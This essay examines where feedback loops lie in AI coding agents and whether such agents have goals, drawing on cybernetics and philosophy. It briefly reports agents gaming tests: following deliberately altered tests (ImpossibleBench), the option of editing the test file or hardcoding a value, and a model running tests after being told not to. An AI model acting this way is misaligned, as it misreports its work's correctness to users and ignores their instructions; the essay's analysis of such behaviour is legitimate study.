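The narrowest boundary surrounds a single forward pass, in which the model computes probabilities for the next token from the context. Even this small edit takes many passes. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) follow one pass through GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The text goes through 96 processing blocks in a fixed order, and the model's parameters stay the same throughout. The model has no memory between passes, so they describe the return of each new token to the input as "externalized" feedback. (Software often saves intermediate results to avoid repeating work, but the text already determines them.) A pass may compare the 2 with the 3, since both are in its input, but it is still open-loop because it never receives the token it helped to choose.

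A wider boundary includes all the passes and the context that grows between them. At this boundary, the model receives its own text back, along with anything the harness adds, so there is a loop. The failure message is an outside signal because the model did not determine that the result would be 2.

The widest of the three boundaries also includes the harness and the test runner. The project's files stay outside, as the room is outside the thermostat. The failure message is now an internal signal, like the current from a thermostat's comparator to the heater. The input from outside is the function's behaviour when it runs.

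| | One forward pass | Model and context | Model, harness and test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Whatever the input contains, such as the request or the 3 | The request, and the 3 in the message | The request, and the 3 in the test file |
| Measured variable | None, since its result does not return to it | The 2 in the message, and the model's own text | The function's actual result |
| Comparator | Possibly part of the computation, but with no loop around it | The test runner, outside; the model, for anything the test does not cover | The test runner and the model, both inside |
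| Disturbance | Altered activations | A changed library, a badly chosen token or a garbled message | A changed library, or another person's edit to the function |

Moving the boundary can turn a disturbance into a malfunction. If a bug in the harness cuts off the end of the message, it is an outside disturbance when the boundary is drawn around the model, but a malfunction when it is drawn around the whole agent, which includes the harness. A library update is a disturbance in both cases.

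Calling a signal "internal" is therefore not very informative unless the boundary is specified. Suppose the model had skipped the test and written that the function returns 3 for 10 items. If the boundary is drawn around the whole agent, that sentence is as internal as the test's failure message. But if a library update changed the function's result, only the test message would change, regardless of the boundary.

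The whole agent can also lack an outside signal, just as a model can. Suppose the model had tried to fix the function by adding 1 to the rounded-down result. The test would pass, because 10 items would give 3 pages, but 8 items would also give 3 pages instead of 2. Unless the model noticed the mistake by rereading, the agent would have no error signal left. A user who complained about an empty last page would then give the agent an outside error signal, as the test runner had done for the model.

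### Is the model open-loop?

Zhang and colleagues draw the line between the model and the harness, and credit all correction to the harness. In their notation, the model picks an action from a distribution

aₜ ~ π(· | c(sₜ))

where s is the state of the run, including the full context and any stored memory, and c selects the part of it that the model receives. The harness updates s with each action and observation. Zhang and colleagues call the model open-loop and conclude that its upgrades may prevent some errors, but that the response to errors "does not improve when the model is upgraded."

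The equation does not support the label "open-loop", which engineers normally use for a controller whose actions do not depend on measurements. The observation enters s, the harness passes some of s to the model, and the next action depends on what the model receives. A model cut off from all observations would be open-loop, but so would any controller cut off from its measurements, such as a thermostat without its thermometer.

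Their experiment does show that harnesses matter. They ran each of three models with each of three harnesses, twice, on 100 bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness kept every earlier step in the context and returned raw error messages. The improved one shortened the context, simplified the tools, retried some failed calls and returned errors in a clearer format. The full one added checks after each step, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table gives the average percentage of bugs fixed.

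| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues chose models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within a point of each other, so small differences between them are unsurprising. For this reason, the researchers limit their main claim to models of similar ability. The harness's large effect on scores also doesn't show which component corrects errors.

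Zhang and colleagues call the minimal harness the "baseline open-loop harness", but it returned raw tool errors to the model. Those errors would be enough for the model to fix the page function, since it would receive the 2 and the 3 and could round up. Measuring what such errors contribute would have required a harness that withheld them.

The word-count experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues is better evidence on whether more capable models respond better to errors. Given equally exact error reports, some models almost always succeeded and others rarely did. This contradicts the claim that the response to an error depends on the harness alone. The result is still consistent with the claim about variance, because the models differed widely in ability and the tasks were short.

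### Who decides to measure

In the page-function example, the harness did not require a test, so there would have been no failure message if the model had not generated a request to run one. A thermostat's thermometer, by contrast, supplies a reading whether or not one is requested.

Models differ in how often they make this choice. In the runs described earlier, GPT-5.2 rarely wrote test files, while Claude Opus 4.5 usually did. Claude Code sometimes obtained test results even after the prompt had told it not to run tests. In those cases, the model chose the commands that produced the feedback, and the harness carried them out.

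A model can also choose a check that provides no evidence about its code. If it misspells the name of a test, for example, the test runner finds no tests to run and reports no failures. That result is as uninformative as the forecast heater's zero error. Zhang and colleagues found in their logs that models using the improved harness sometimes treated a failed command or an empty selection of tests as useful evidence. The full harness often flagged such commands before the model submitted its work.

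The full harness fixed 1.5 to 9 percentage points more bugs than the improved one, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of this gain to better verification. Several features changed at once, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the flags. A flag helps only if the model then runs a proper test or changes its code, so correction here depends on the harness and the model together.

### Does feedback make a purpose?

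The boundaries locate the comparator, but they do not determine whose goal the agent pursues when it fixes the function. One person wrote the 3 in the test, and another asked for the function. Philosophers have disputed a similar question about servomechanisms, machines that steer by feedback, since the 1943 paper by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow. Rosenblueth and colleagues called such machines, including their target-seeking torpedo, "intrinsically purposeful". They contrasted the torpedo with a gun, which a person may use for a purpose but which does not seek a target itself.

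The philosopher Richard Taylor objected to this in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He restated negative feedback as an arrangement in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. Many things seem to fit that description without wanting anything. According to Tugby's *Teleology* (2024), one of Taylor's examples was a pendulum that returns to its lowest point after a gust of wind. People who describe the lowest point as the pendulum's goal may be reading a purpose into it.

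In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical controls, rather than a human driver, steered it.

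Perhaps it makes no difference to predicting where the car will go whether a driver or mechanical controls steer it. But a critic can accept this and still deny that the mechanical car has a purpose, arguing that a purpose also requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The driver has both, but the car's path alone does not show whether the controls have either.

Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have accepted that simple things can have purposes. Tugby reports that their examples included a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel. They also argued that a machine's purpose could differ from its designer's, as when a weapon reliably pursues targets that nobody meant it to attack. On their view, the coding agent's goal is whatever its behaviour tends toward under disturbance. If it keeps editing until the tests pass, passing the tests is its own goal, whether or not the user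 shares it. On a view like Taylor's, the repaired function serves only the purposes of the people who wanted it.

### Goals that do not exist

The 1943 paper required "signals from the goal", but a goal that does not exist cannot send any. Tugby traces this objection to Taylor's second contribution to the dispute, also from 1950. Scientists may search for an element that does not exist, and their search still has a goal. In a later example by the philosopher Israel Scheffler, a dog trapped in a cave seems to be trying to get out when it paws at a door that never opens.

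The page function has a mild form of the same problem. When the test fails, the correct function does not exist yet, so no signal can come from it. The failure message comes from comparing the faulty function's result with a number in a file. A loop can therefore correct toward a state that has never occurred if it has a stored description of that state and a measurement to compare with it. This is also why an agent can keep editing when the tests contradict each other and no program could pass them all.

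Some philosophers have defended the cybernetic account in a similar way. Tugby describes Fred Adams's proposal that a feedback system's goal depends on a representation inside it, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby doubts that a thermostat represents anything to itself, since representation seems to require something like a mind. The subtraction works either way, but the doubt matters for deciding whose goal it is. If the 3 stands for a correct page count only because the developers use it that way, then the goal it represents is theirs.

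Another defence uses counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in other circumstances. On this view, the dog has the goal of leaving because it would leave if the door opened. For the coding agent, one could change the 3 in the test to a 4 and see what the agent does. An agent that is pursuing the request should keep the correct function and report the conflict, while one that is trying to pass the tests should change the function. ImpossibleBench ran such experiments, and GPT-5 often followed the altered tests.

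Counterfactuals can mislead, though. Tugby imagines that the dog wants to get out until the door opens onto freezing air, then decides to stay inside. Similarly, altering a test may change what the agent is trying to do, so its response may not reveal what it was trying to do before. Requiring that the goal stay the same would make the account circular, because the account is supposed to explain what a goal is.

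### Control of what comes back

Powers thought Wiener's diagrams had misled psychologists by describing control from the user's point of view. A control system controls what it senses. Its other effects may matter to the user, but they play no part in the control. Engineers make such a system useful by ensuring that its input depends strictly on the effect the user wants and protecting that input from all other influences.

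Coding agents need the same protection. The agent can remove the error by making the function return 3 or by changing the 3 in the test file to 2. Making the test file read-only prevents the second, but the agent could still write a function that returns 3 for every list, since the test checks only one list.

Powers also held that an organism sets its own references, whereas an artificial control system takes its reference from its user. A language model fits neither group neatly. The agents that followed altered tests show that a user's request does not set the model's reference as a dial would. But training shaped which requests the model adopts, and the model did not choose its training.

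Under Powers's approach, the answer depends on what the agent is controlling. If its revisions tend toward a correct page count, it was controlling for the repaired function, and the user's goal has become its reference. If they tend only toward a passing test, the correct page count is a side effect, even though the user wanted it.

### A stake in the result

Some critics think that no description of feedback, however complete, is enough to show that a system has a goal. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, considers a marble in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom from any side but has no goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel had tried to exclude such cases by requiring several independent variables. Bedau answers with a pendulum with a steel weight and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism both return the weight to the same point, but the pendulum still has no goal.

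A better answer to these examples is to require a feedback mechanism with a detector, which Tugby notes excludes both marbles and pendulums. The coding agent would meet this requirement because the test runner detects the function's result. But Bedau argues that such definitions fail because they try to leave out value. If so, we have to ask who a correct page count is good for, and the obvious answer is the people who use the program.

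The philosopher Hans Jonas made a related objection in the 1950s, that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. An animal has to keep taking in food and air to survive, so it has a stake in what its actions achieve. A servomechanism has no stake in reaching its target, because it exists whether it is running or switched off. For Jonas, the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fire it, and the coding agent would serve its user's.

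One difficulty for this view is that people pursue many goals that do nothing for their survival, such as finishing a crossword. Jonas could reply that only a being with needs can come to care about a crossword. That may be true, but it needs an argument beyond the observation that living things must eat.

Organizational accounts make the idea of a stake more definite. They hold that a system has norms of its own only if its activity helps maintain the system that produces that activity. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body alive, and the body keeps the heart alive. A heart that pumps badly therefore fails by a standard that comes from the organism rather than an observer.

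Barandiaran and Almendros, who draw on this tradition, set three conditions for an autonomous agent and conclude that language models do not fully meet any of them. The first is individuality, which requires a system to be a product of its own activity. A language model is not produced by its own activity, or even directly affected by it. The second is normativity, which requires the system to generate its own norms or goals. The third requires the system to be the origin and sustained source of its interaction with its surroundings, and they find that language models fail this condition only partially.

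Whether the claim about activity holds depends on where the boundary is drawn. Fixing the page function leaves the model's parameters unchanged but changes the context, which affects everything the model does next. The whole agent also changes the project's files. Finding food lets an animal go on living, but these changes do not maintain the agent. They tend to end its activity, because the run stops once the tests pass.

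Success does help a model survive, since companies keep running the models that fix bugs well. But the company maintains the model, as a carpenter maintains a good hammer, and that does not make fixing bugs the model's own goal any more than it makes driving nails the hammer's.

Barandiaran and Almendros call a language model an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks", rather than merely a tool like a hammer. It can take part in purposefully structured tasks without having a purpose itself. They also argue that people working with such models can form intentions in a new way, with the model helping to form the intention as well as carry it out. If the user had asked only for a tidier list and the model had suggested pages, the goal of a correct page count would still be the user's, but the model would have helped to form it.

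A harder case for the organizational view is an agent that repairs its own harness. Suppose the page function were part of the software that manages the agent's context, and the bug made long runs crash. Fixing it would help keep the agent running, which is closer to what a heart does. But people would still supply the hardware and electricity and start each run. The agent would also have made the same fix in response to the same failed test if the function had belonged to a program with no effect on the agent.
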